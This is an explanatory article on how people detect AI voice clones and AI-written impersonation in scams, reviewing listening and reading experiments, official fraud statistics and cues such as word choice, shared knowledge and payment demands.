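# How people detect AI voice and text impersonation through word choice and context

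## What AI impersonation is and which cues can expose it

AI impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to pass for a particular real person, mainly through voice or text. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a specific person, such as a grandson or a company director. In text impersonation, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) writes messages in a specific person's name and style. Criminals use both, mostly to get money.

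The "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble and asks for cash, goes back decades, well before AI voice cloning. The voice used to be the least convincing part of the impersonation, but cloning has largely fixed that. To work out who is calling, people therefore also have to consider the caller's words, what the caller knows and the circumstances of the call.

### How software copies a voice

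Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe the usual design of a voice-cloning system. A speaker encoder converts a recording of the target into a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about the voice. A second component uses that list and a text to predict how the speaker would sound saying the text. Its output is often a spectrogram, which maps how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A third component, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into audible speech.

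Voice-cloning systems do most of their learning beforehand, on many hours of other people's speech, so they need only a short recording of the target to identify which voice to produce. Early systems needed a new database of recordings for every new voice, but recent ones need only a few seconds of speech. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a test by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech gave an 85% match to the speaker. McAfee sells protection against scams, and the match score does not measure how many relatives would be fooled. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six cloning products in 2025 and found that four let researchers easily clone a voice from public audio after simply ticking a box to declare that they had the right to do it.

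The cues a listener can notice depend on how the criminal uses the clone. In the simplest use, someone writes a script, the software reads it in the cloned voice, and the criminal plays the recording over the phone. The recording cannot answer questions. For a live conversation, DFN's *AI Voice Cloning* describes two methods. The criminal can type replies for the clone to speak, or can talk normally while a "voice skinning" tool changes the sound. Engineers call the second method voice conversion. It keeps the words but replaces the speaker's timbre with another person's, so the vocabulary and phrasing are still the criminal's. The accent may be too, because conversion systems do not reliably carry over the target's accent, as Sun and colleagues point out. A language model can also write the replies for a clone to read aloud, so nobody on the criminal's side has to speak.

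### How a language model copies a writer

A language model generates text by predicting what comes next from the text before it. If that text includes a few dozen of somebody's messages, the model tends to copy the person's greeting, missing full stops and favourite abbreviation. Such habits of vocabulary, phrasing, spelling and punctuation make up a person's idiolect. Imitation from examples doesn't change the model, so the effect disappears when the examples are removed. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a larger collection of the person's writing, which changes its internal parameters until it writes in that person's style by default.

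Examples and fine-tuning mostly help a model imitate how someone writes, while stored messages can also provide facts. Software searches an archive of old correspondence for anything relevant to the current exchange and passes it to the model as it writes. An imitation built on a hijacked mailbox could match the owner's spelling and also ask how the dog is doing after Tuesday's operation. One built on public posts could probably match only the spelling.

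### A family-emergency call from ring to payment

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. According to Arshad, a man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Then a panicked voice that she took to be her daughter's said, "I love you, mom, I'm so sorry, I'm so scared". The voice cut off and the man took over. He asked whether anyone was with her, ordered her not to speak, and told her to get dressed and leave the house at once. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He finally sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she found nobody there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

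The voice may have been an AI clone. The main evidence is that Del Mastro recognized it, and police were still investigating in October. If so, the clone only had to be convincing for a few seconds of crying, with no questions to answer, before a stranger took over in his own voice. After that, the deception depended on keeping her busy and alone, and stopping her from calling her daughter's number.

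Del Mastro's phone showed a number she did not know, but it could have shown her daughter's. In a July 2026 notice about scammers who pose as its staff, the FBI lists caller ID spoofing among their usual tricks. Spoofing means that the caller's equipment sends a false number with the call. The receiving phone displays the contact name saved for that number, so a stranger's call can appear under the name "Daughter". Spoofing does not affect outgoing calls, so someone who hangs up and dials the daughter's number reaches the daughter.

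Other versions of the scam use a different story with the same structure. Callers often do research first. South Dakota Consumer Protection's *Grandkid Scams* warns that they take real names, ages and events from social media or hacked accounts. Wu, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, describes a "grandchild" who speaks softly or has an excuse for sounding different, begs for secrecy because of a supposed gag order, and may pass the phone to a "lawyer". She says a courier then comes to the door for the cash. More often, according to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the caller wants a wire transfer, cryptocurrency, a payment through an app, or the numbers on the back of a gift card.

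### Machine, person and request

Someone who receives such a call or message has to decide whether a machine produced it, whether it comes from the person it names, and whether the request is genuine. Researchers call the first decision an authenticity judgement and the second an identity judgement. People tend to treat all three as a single question, though the answers can differ.

Suppose a father who is unsure of his spelling has a chatbot draft a text asking his son to pick up a prescription on the way home. The father sends the text himself, and he does need the prescription. If the son ignores the text because he recognizes the chatbot's phrasing, he makes a bad decision even though he is right that a machine wrote it.

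Impersonation doesn't require AI. *United States of Scams* (Gallup, 2026) includes an interview with a woman in her twenties who got a message from a friend's social media account asking to borrow $60. The friend was sometimes short of money and had asked before, so the request didn't seem suspicious, but someone had taken over his account. A person could easily have typed the message, and in that case a truthful assurance that she wasn't talking to a machine would not have protected her.

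Finally, a caller can pass every test of authenticity and identity and still lie. For example, a real grandson might call his grandmother in his own voice and say he needs rent money when he means to pay a gambling debt.

Signs that a machine produced a message are much stronger evidence of impersonation on the phone than in writing. People rarely call relatives using a synthetic voice, so a listener who is confident of hearing one has good reason to doubt the caller, though there are exceptions, such as people who use synthetic speech because of a disability. In writing, many people now use chatbots to draft honest messages.

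### Sound, words, knowledge and situation

The cues that might expose an impostor fall into four classes, of which sound is the one most people think of. Sun and colleagues explain that a model trained to minimise its average error drifts towards the average speaker, so a clone can sound human but lack what is peculiar to one person. Its accent can slip on rare words. Creaky voice and drawn-out phrase endings are also hard for current systems to control for individual speakers. But a phone line or sobbing can easily hide such fine details. In one experiment that the survey cites, listeners took clones for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

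The second class of cues is word choice and style. In its notice, the FBI tells people to listen closely to "tone and word choice", because a clone and a known contact can sound nearly identical, but it offers no evidence that this works. The advice makes some sense when a stranger supplies the words, as in voice conversion. It makes less sense when a language model can copy the person's own messages, and even less when there are hardly any words to judge, as in Del Mastro's case, where almost any frightened daughter might have said what he heard.

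Knowledge cues arise when the other party gets wrong, or doesn't know, something the real person would know. Such a knowledge slip may happen by chance, or the target may provoke one by asking about shared history or recent events, which is known as contextual probing. A wrong answer is strong evidence of impersonation unless the real person might plausibly have forgotten. A right answer is reassuring only to the extent that the fact is private, and a short search will usually turn up a grandchild's name and college. Families can set up a more reliable check by agreeing on a code word in advance. Both methods still depend on someone remembering to ask. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes Jennifer DeStefano, who was deceived by a clone of her daughter's voice and told a Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a loved one in despair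 to check who it is.

The remaining cues are situational: the channel, timing, urgency, demand for secrecy and form of payment. DFN considers these the strongest warning signs. A good argument for this view is that better software improves the voice, but the criminal still has to collect the money before the target checks the story, preferably in a form that no bank can reverse.

Some situational cues are much more useful than others, though. A daughter who had really broken her phone in a car crash would also call from an unfamiliar number, crying and asking for immediate help. She is much less likely to ask for gift cards or forbid her mother to tell anyone. Small frauds may have no unusual features. In Gallup's survey, payment apps were the most common method among scam victims who sent the money themselves, used by 42%, but real friends often ask for $60 that way too.

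### Scoring the people who judge

To test whether any of these cues works, an experimenter plays or shows people a mix of real and fake items, asks them to judge which are fake, and counts hits and false alarms. A hit is a fake item that the judge calls fake, and a false alarm is a real item that the judge calls fake. Accuracy is the share of all items that the judge gets right. The table gives invented results for four listeners, who each hear 100 clones and 100 real recordings.

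| Listener | Hits (of 100 clones) | False alarms (of 100 real voices) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 5 | 72.5% | 1.64 |
| Suspicious | 95 | 50 | 72.5% | 1.64 |
| Balanced | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 |
| Cries "fake" at nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 |

The last listener catches 90% of the clones and has no ability whatever to tell them from real voices. A hit rate on its own is therefore close to meaningless. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") deals with this by setting the two rates against each other:

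d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 5% becomes −1.64. When both rates are equal, d′ is zero. The trusting and the suspicious listener have the same d′ because they hear the difference equally well and differ only in how readily they call a voice fake.

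Accuracy also depends on what share of the recordings are clones. If only one recording in a hundred were a clone, the trusting listener would score about 95% and the suspicious one about 50%, though d′ would not change for either. Accuracy in a laboratory test where half the recordings are clones is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on a family's ordinary phone calls.

Experiments on identity often report a pass rate instead, the share of trials in which judges accept the other party as the real person. An imitation's pass rate needs to be compared with the real person's. Suppose an imitation of a friend passes 60% of the time. If the real friend passes 95% of the time under the same conditions, judges are telling the two apart fairly well (d′ is about 1.4). If the real friend passes only 65% of the time, judges are close to guessing (d′ is about 0.1).

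### What the official figures count

The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893,346,472. That is about 2% of all complaints for the year and 4% of all losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI had not reported AI losses separately before, so there is no earlier year to compare.

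Very little of the $893 million clearly concerns AI impersonation of relatives. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, and much of that involves invented advisers and fake celebrity endorsements. The FBI reports just over $5 million in losses from "distress" scams, the category that includes impersonating a grandchild. DFN calls these losses "confirmed", but the FBI says victims "claimed" them and leaves open whether AI played a part in every case. Imitating a boss looks more lucrative. Losses from 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals trick a firm into sending a payment, came to $30 million, or about $224,000 each.

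The label "AI related" is also imprecise, because it means only that the complaint mentions AI. The count therefore misses victims who never suspected a clone and includes those who blamed AI when the voice was really an accomplice crying into a phone. The FBI notes that investment scams as a whole cost over $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The FBI may be right, but AI-related losses would also fall short of that total if most of those scams had used no AI.

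Most scam victims do not report their losses to a federal agency. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults and estimated that about 15 million had lost a total of $68 billion to scams in 2025. Losses reported to the FTC came to $16 billion. Only 13% of the scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Small losses were reported least often: 3% of scams under $125 were reported, compared with 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Another survey, summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that 15% of victims had told federal law enforcement, compared with 7% in Gallup's survey.

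Respondents to Gallup's survey thought 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If that share applies to all 15 million victims, about 1.8 million people were affected, or roughly 80 for every AI-related complaint the FBI counted. The ratio is crude because the 12% relies on victims' impressions and includes fake celebrity videos as well as impersonations of relatives. It also leaves out attempts in which nobody lost money. A grandmother who realises that a caller is not her grandson and hangs up is not included, and she has little reason to file a complaint with the FBI.

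## Listening experiments with strange and familiar voices

Crime figures can't show how often people notice a cloned voice, so researchers play volunteers a mix of real and synthetic clips and count the correct answers. In some experiments volunteers judge who is speaking (identity), and in others they judge whether the voice is human or machine (authenticity).

### Who is speaking

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, collected both kinds of judgement on one set of voices. The voices belonged to 220 Americans who had read sentences aloud and answered open-ended questions. The researchers cloned each voice from the person's first two recordings, using a cheap commercial service from ElevenLabs, and had the clone speak transcripts of the person's recordings. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who said whether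 both came from the same person. They did not tell these listeners that some voices might be synthetic.

When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" 100% of the time. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the figure was 83.3%. For two different people it was 11.1%, even though software had picked the second speaker for having a similar voice, so listeners could usually tell similar voices apart. The clones were not perfect copies, since about 59% of the listeners answered "same" for every real pair but only 27% did so for every pair that contained a clone. The figure of about 80% that Sun and colleagues cite comes from this experiment.

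Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a much larger test with a newer commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3, collecting 124,876 same-or-different answers from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the speaker in only 59% of answers, which looks worse than the earlier result, but they also rejected many genuine recordings. They accepted a second real recording of the same person 69% of the time, only ten points more often than the clone. They mistook a different person of the same gender, age bracket and accent group for the speaker 26% of the time. The d′ between clone and real person works out at about 0.3, compared with about 1.1 between the real person and somebody else.

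The scores were probably lower overall because people sound different from one occasion to the next. When Tang and Groh cut both clips from a single recording, listeners accepted 91% of the pairs. Barrington's speakers made all their clips through the same web application, so their microphones and moods probably varied less than those of celebrities in different interviews. On a family call, a grandson ringing from a car park doesn't sound quite as he did at lunch. His grandmother has to allow for such differences, but the more she allows for them, the more likely she is to accept a clone.

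Results also varied widely between clones. Most listeners answered "different" on 26% of the clone pairs in VIPBench, while nearly everyone accepted some of the other clones. Some of that variation is chance, because each clone received only about ten answers. Accent explains some of the rest, at least in other experiments. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) reports that listeners found clones of accented speakers less similar to their originals than clones of standard speakers, and also easier to understand than the original speech. The software apparently weakens an accent as it copies the voice. A family may therefore be slightly more likely to notice a clone of a grandfather's voice if he has a strong accent.

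### Human or machine

For their authenticity test, Barrington and colleagues recruited another 300 people, played them two labelled examples each of real and cloned speech, and then asked them to classify single clips as real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. These rates are only a little better than guessing, and about one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

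Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found listeners even less able to detect AI voices. They compared clones with "generic" AI voices, which ElevenLabs' software generates from a description such as "young British woman" without copying anybody. Fifty British residents heard 40 human voices mixed with 40 generic ones. Another fifty heard the same human voices mixed with their clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. A third group of fifty heard all three kinds. Every voice read one sentence from a standard passage about rainbows.

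| Experiment | Synthetic voices | Real voices called human | Synthetic voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 67% | 39% | about 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | Generic | 81% | 41% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues, second group | Clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, third group | Clones | 72% | 70% | 0.13 |

The d′ for Barrington's listeners is approximate because it comes from the group's average rates, not from each listener's own. For the clones in Lavan's experiments, d′ is very close to zero, which means the listeners distinguished clones from real voices at about chance level. They were also biased towards answering "human".

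Lavan's first two groups heard the same human recordings, but listeners who heard them among generic voices called 81% of them human, while those who heard them among clones called 62% human. Lavan and colleagues suspect that convincing fakes made people second-guess real voices. If this also happens at home, a family that learns to fear clones will start to doubt genuine calls.

Both teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, but they prepared their clips differently, which may explain the gap between a d′ of 0.7 and one of 0.1. Lavan and colleagues gave the software more speech to copy and replaced clones that had audible glitches. They also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every clip, real and cloned. Barrington and colleagues kept these natural noises and included unscripted talk. A criminal who plays a prepared recording can also discard the bad versions and keep the best one,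 so the careful preparation in Lavan's experiment is less unfair to the listeners than it might seem.

Listeners did somewhat better in earlier experiments. Mai and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin for *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, and the listeners caught 73% of the fakes. Barrington and colleagues put the overall accuracy in that experiment at 70.4% and note that it used only one speaker per language, with clips of 2 to 11 seconds. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 experiments for *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that a large share reported accuracies between 60% and 80%.

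Better software probably explains much of the drop from 73% to 61% to 42% (the share of clones that Lavan's second group caught). But the three experiments differ in speakers, clip length, listeners and editing, and nobody has run the same test every year. One of the studies in Gohsen's review found that the choice of synthesis method alone could change average accuracy by up to 20%.

### Sixteen scam calls and a score of 37.5%

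*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested speech closer to real fraud than a sentence about rainbows. Its scripts were the openings of four scam calls about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Between them, two American men recorded each script once calmly and once urgently, and two generic voices from the service Play.ht did the same, giving eight human and eight synthetic clips. Neither synthetic voice imitated a particular person, so the experiment tests only authenticity.

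The 22 participants classified each clip as AI, human or uncertain, and got 132 of 352 answers right (37.5%). Bhatti and colleagues describe this as "reliably worse than random guessing", but also report a d′ of about zero, which would mean the listeners could not tell the two kinds of voice apart. At first these results seem to conflict, because people who consistently score well below half on a two-way choice must be hearing some difference.

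The scoring explains most of the conflict. Bhatti and colleagues counted every "uncertain" as a wrong answer and then compared the total with 50%, the score expected from guessing between the two labels. A listener who hears no difference might answer "AI" to 40% of the clips, "human" to 40% and "uncertain" to 20%. He gets 40% right. His d′ is zero, because he calls human and synthetic clips "AI" equally often. His "uncertain" answers put him ten percentage points below the 50% baseline, even though he is no worse at hearing the difference than someone who guesses every time.

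Bhatti's listeners seem to have done much the same. The shares reported for each clip imply that between 42% and 47% of their definite answers were right. But those answers all concern the same 16 clips and four voices. If one of the two human speakers sounded stiff, many listeners would make the same mistake, and the significance test that Bhatti and colleagues used treats each of those mistakes as independent. The experiment gives good reason to think that these listeners could not tell the voices apart, but it doesn't show that people do worse than chance.

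Participants made errors in both directions. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" was the most common for five of the eight human clips. Many participants were also sure of their wrong answers. For the calm, synthetic bank call, 73% answered "human", and the most frequent confidence rating was "very confident".

### Why pauses, breaths and "um" mislead

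Bhatti and colleagues asked participants to explain each answer. The largest group of reasons they describe concerns filler words, hesitations, pauses, stutters and audible breathing, which participants nearly always took as signs of a person. One wrote, "He faltered in the speech at least once". But the researchers had typed the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so fillers were as common in the synthetic clips as in the human ones and couldn't help participants tell them apart.

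Emotion was a similarly unreliable cue. Listeners attributed lively, urgent speech to humans and flat speech to machines, so they misjudged lively software and flat-sounding actors. Some distrusted voices that sounded too smooth. This was reasonable when computers spoke smoothly and people didn't, but software can now hesitate on request, and a person can read a script without stumbling.

Breaths and hesitations may still help listeners tell real voices from fake ones when the faker hasn't added them. In Barrington's authenticity test, six recordings were judged correctly by every listener who heard them. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained mouth clicks, "ums" and background noise. But listening for noise did not work as a general method. Participants in Barrington's two tests mentioned background noise 79 times, and the researchers found no significant effect of noise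 levels on performance. Phone calls also add their own noise. A criminal who talks through voice-conversion software doesn't need to fake hesitations, because the software converts his own natural speech.

People don't agree on what the cues mean. Bhatti's listeners thought that stuttering sounded human, but in a test by Gohsen and colleagues with newsreaders' voices, participants gave stumbling over words as a reason to call a clip fake. Some thought a hoarse voice was real, and others thought it was synthetic. One person took a relaxed delivery as a sign of a real speaker, and another took an irritated tone as a sign of a fake. Anyone can find a reason of this kind for either answer, which may be why confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. When Gohsen's participants only had to listen, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.06, which is close to zero.

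### Training, practice and distraction

Training might help people who listen for the wrong things. Bhalli and colleagues taught students to listen for linguistic features of speech that experts had identified. Gohsen and colleagues, who review the experiment, report that such sessions can improve detection. The gain was clearest on clips the students had first been unsure about. However, many of the clips came from a collection assembled in 2019, so the students may have learned the faults of older software and little about today's.

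Lighter instruction has helped less. Mai and colleagues found that hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved people's results only slightly. Barrington's listeners had examples too. In Bhatti's experiment, nine of the 22 participants had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme, and they misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16, compared with 10 for the whole group. Those programmes may never have mentioned synthetic voices, so this is weak evidence about audio training. A course would have to raise d′ to prove effective, because students who merely became more suspicious would also catch more clones.

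Scam victims can rarely concentrate on a voice, so Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes detection harder. They cloned the voices of four well-known British and American newsreaders, training a model on at least an hour of each voice. Thirty people aged 20 to 36 heard a short genuine sample of each newsreader and then the clones. For half of the clips, the participants also watched digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

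Accuracy was 68% without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen participants found the two conditions equally difficult and six found the version with digits easier, so the task can't have been very taxing. It also involved no fear, no stranger giving orders and no money, so the result doesn't show that a frightened parent hears as well as a calm one.

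In a follow-up, the same people judged news videos in which the newsreader spoke off screen, and their accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that having something to watch while listening may help some people focus. Practice could also explain the rise, because the videos always came last, after each participant had judged 48 clips of the same four voices. The researchers looked for a learning effect within the first part of the experiment and found only a small rise, from 65% to 68%, which was not statistically significant. But each person judged just eight videos, and these were different recordings from the earlier ones, so it's hard to say what caused the improvement.

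### The professor whose clone fooled his colleagues

Almost all of these listeners were judging strangers or people they knew only from broadcasts, whereas a mother who hears her daughter's voice has decades of experience with it. Tang and Groh recount psychologists' findings that people recognise a familiar voice from long-term memory but match unfamiliar voices by comparing how they sound, which is much less accurate. People who know a speaker are also less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people.

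Familiarity with a voice could make a clone easier or harder to detect. A mother knows how her daughter says "hello", so she might notice a copy that gets it wrong. But she is also used to her daughter sounding odd with a cold, after a bad night or on a poor line, so she might excuse the error.

*Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (Barnekow, Binder and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could detect a clone of a professor's voice. The researchers, at a university in Offenburg, trained an early speech model on about three hours of the professor's recordings. They made 11 fake clips, some with sentences such as "Please enter A+ as a grade", and mixed them with ten real ones. They then asked 102 people how real or fake each clip sounded. Overall, the participants detected 37% of the fakes, but many participants had never heard the professor before. Gohsen and colleagues write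 that the participants knew the professor, which makes the result seem to show that familiarity doesn't help.

| Listeners | Number | Fakes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 55% |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 63% |
| Faculty members and colleagues | 17 | 27% |
| Others, about two thirds of whom did not know his voice | 52 | 27% |

Together, the three groups that knew him detected about 48% of the fakes, compared with 27% for the mostly unfamiliar group. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the colleagues also knew him and did no better than the mostly unfamiliar group. Barnekow and colleagues offer other explanations for the students' success. The students were younger and probably had better hearing, they studied computing, and they may have been keener to do well. Some listeners may also have ignored the request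 to play each clip only once, which would have let them compare clips.

Participants could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea". Barnekow and colleagues dropped the "no idea" answers, 14% of the total, and gave the two "rather" answers half weight. If a half-weighted answer earns half a point, someone who correctly answered "rather fake" to every fake would score only 50%. So the 37% result, like Bhatti's 37.5%, does not show that listeners did worse than chance. Participants also judged only whether the voice was real or fake. Nobody asked the professor's colleagues whether the voice was his, and they may well have thought it was.

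### Friends, relatives and one's own voice

In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, which is closer to a family's situation. Forty-seven of these people then rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, and 47 strangers rated the same clips.

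The strangers tended to rate the clones above the real recordings. People who knew the voice rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about the same. They gave higher ratings to clones that they found more like the original speaker. Rosi and colleagues think cloning software may pull accents and speaking styles towards a common norm, which strangers like but a friend would hear as a loss.

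So people who know a voice do seem to pick up on something in a clone that strangers miss, but that may not protect them. They can rate a voice as less trustworthy without suspecting an impostor. A woman might think her friend sounds a little cold today and still have no doubt that it is her friend.

In Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI and my mother couldn't tell the difference*, a journalist had members of his family listen to 12 paragraphs and say which were in his real voice and which were in a clone's. His wife, sister, brother and mother-in-law got all 12 right. His father got ten, and his mother got five, about what guessing would produce. The chance of guessing all 12 correctly is one in 4,096, so four perfect scores can't be luck. Online, some strangers got every paragraph wrong, and one described his real voice as that of "a mopey person with a cold". Familiarity clearly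 helped most of this family with this clone. The exception was his mother, and parents are among the people such scams target. The test included only six relatives, and all of them knew that a clone was among the clips.

*VoiceMorph* (Shimizu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people can tolerate surprisingly large changes to their own voice. The study blended the voices of 21 participants step by step into somebody else's, and the participants stopped recognising themselves only when the other voice made up about 35% of the mixture. One's own voice is an unusual test case, however, because few people often hear it as others hear it.

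A cloned voice can also be both recognisable and detectably artificial. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) describes participants who met a character that spoke in a clone of a voice they knew, and many recognised the speaker. The paper argues that recognition can be high even where people detect that the voice is synthetic only slightly more often than chance. It also argues that a familiar voice prompts listeners to compare it with the person they remember, which may make mismatches stand out. On this account, listeners recognise the speaker first and notice something wrong only afterwards, if at all, so a caller who hands over to a "lawyer" after ten seconds gives them little time to notice.

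In *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes an experiment with clips of a well-known politician. Listeners' opinions of the politician swayed their answers about whether the speech was human or AI-generated. CREST suggests that a stranger's voice may be easier to assess impartially. Its researchers planned to test the voices of family and friends next, which would be more informative because most people feel differently about relatives and friends than about politicians.

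Knowing the speaker probably helps, but not reliably. The friends in Rosi's experiment reacted to clones differently from strangers, the students who had met the professor did better than strangers, and four of the journalist's relatives made no mistakes. The professor's colleagues and the journalist's mother are counterexamples. The evidence comes from one set of ratings, one survey with small groups and old software, and one family. None of it gives a usable estimate of how often a parent would accept a current clone of their child's voice.

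### The same words in every clip

Most of these experiments deliberately keep the words the same. Bhatti's human and synthetic callers read identical scripts. Lavan's voices all drew on the same four sentences. Gohsen and colleagues transcribed the real news clips and had the clones read the transcripts. If the fakes had used different words, listeners might have spotted them by their wording, and the researchers could not have said how much the sound contributed. The match is even closer in Barrington's experiment, where each clone spoke the words of the person it imitated, so a listener who knew that person would have heard their own phrases.

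The low scores therefore indicate that listeners can tell little from the sound of a good clone. They don't measure whether listeners would have noticed a wrong nickname, a request for an unlikely favour, or a caller who had forgotten that the family dog had died. Some participants tried to use such cues anyway. One of Gohsen's listeners called a clip fake because the news item sounded AI-written, although the real newsreader had read the same item. The review by Gohsen and colleagues also mentions an experiment in which more people answered "fake" when the speaker named a political candidate. Content influenced these listeners even though it couldn't help them tell real voices from fake ones in these tests. It may be much more useful in a real call, so other researchers either ask people to judge transcripts or phone people who have had no warning.

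VIPBench is a partial exception. Tang and Groh took their real clips from interviews and podcasts, but had the clones speak sentences picked at random from other people's podcasts. Some listeners may have rejected a clone because the sentence didn't suit the speaker, and there is no way to separate those rejections from ones based on sound. But most listeners would have had little idea what suited the speaker, since listeners failed to pick the right name from a list of four in 78% of answers.

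Listeners also can't interrupt or question a recorded clip. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking, for example with open-ended questions, because their listeners judged authenticity better when clips were longer or unscripted. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. In their identity test, listeners gave more "same" answers when clips were longer, counting real pairs and pairs with a clone together. A longer conversation might therefore make a synthetic voice easier to detect but also make the listener surer of who is calling.

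## Reading experiments on word choice in AI-written text

In reading experiments, researchers give people some text and ask who or what wrote it. Like someone who has received a single text message and hasn't replied, the participants have no voice to judge and can't learn more from the sender. Most of these experiments test authenticity judgements, but a few also test whether readers notice that the named author didn't write the text.

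### Family stories, long words and other misleading signs

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. Real users had written some, and language models from before ChatGPT had generated the rest. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or telling them after each answer whether they were right made almost no difference.

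The readers agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing at random. They shared ideas about how a machine writes, but most of those ideas were wrong.

| Feature of the self-description | What readers took it for | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | Human |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
| First person and family topics | Human | Neither |

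Another group of readers marked texts that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without having to say who had written them. A simple rule based on those marks identified the source 58.8% of the time, so readers who had used only these two signs would have done better than the people who tried to spot AI directly.

Jakesch and colleagues then showed how a deceiver could exploit these mistaken ideas. They trained software to predict which self-descriptions readers would think were human, and used it to select from AI-generated ones. New readers called 65.7% of the selected descriptions human, compared with 51.7% of those written by people. A scammer can easily use the same signs, and a plea from a supposed grandson is likely to be in the first person and about family anyway.

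The people who wrote the genuine self-descriptions had no reason to prove that they were human. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) tested whether having such a reason would help people come across as human. They asked 530 people to write advice to a friend with relationship problems, and had GPT-4 write the same number of texts. They told some of the people, and GPT-4 in some runs, that readers would judge the source of the text, so it should come across as human.

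Without that instruction, readers did fairly well. In a random pair of one human text and one GPT-4 text, the human text would have the higher "human" rating about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the instruction, the figure fell to 62%. Almost all of the change came from GPT-4, whose average rating rose by 39%, while the human writers' rose by 3%. Telling writers to avoid sounding like a language model had much the same effect in a later experiment. Readers also did worse when the task was to describe the relationship rather than give advice, with a figure of only about 60% even without the instruction.

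To sound more human, GPT-4 mostly changed its style, replacing "dear friend" with "hey", occasionally adding "lol" and choosing shorter, more common words. It still used rarer words than the human writers, and ranking the texts by word frequency alone could have separated them almost perfectly. Readers only partly used this cue, and they relied on it less when GPT-4's texts were meant to sound human. They also made little use of spelling mistakes, which were about six times as common in the human texts.

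Long words and rare phrases pointed to human writers in Jakesch's experiments but to the machine in Kleinberg's. Although the two teams used different kinds of text and different models, someone who applied the rule from the first experiments to the second would have been wrong. Spelling mistakes pointed to human writers in both, but that offers little reassurance to the target of a fraud, because human criminals make spelling mistakes too.

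### Readers who write with chatbots

Some people are very good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read 60 articles. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing, and the other four did not use them for writing.

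| Readers | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not write with language models | 57% | 52% | about 0.1 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 4% | about 3.2 |

The first group was almost as confident as the second. The five frequent users then judged four more batches, including articles by other models, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

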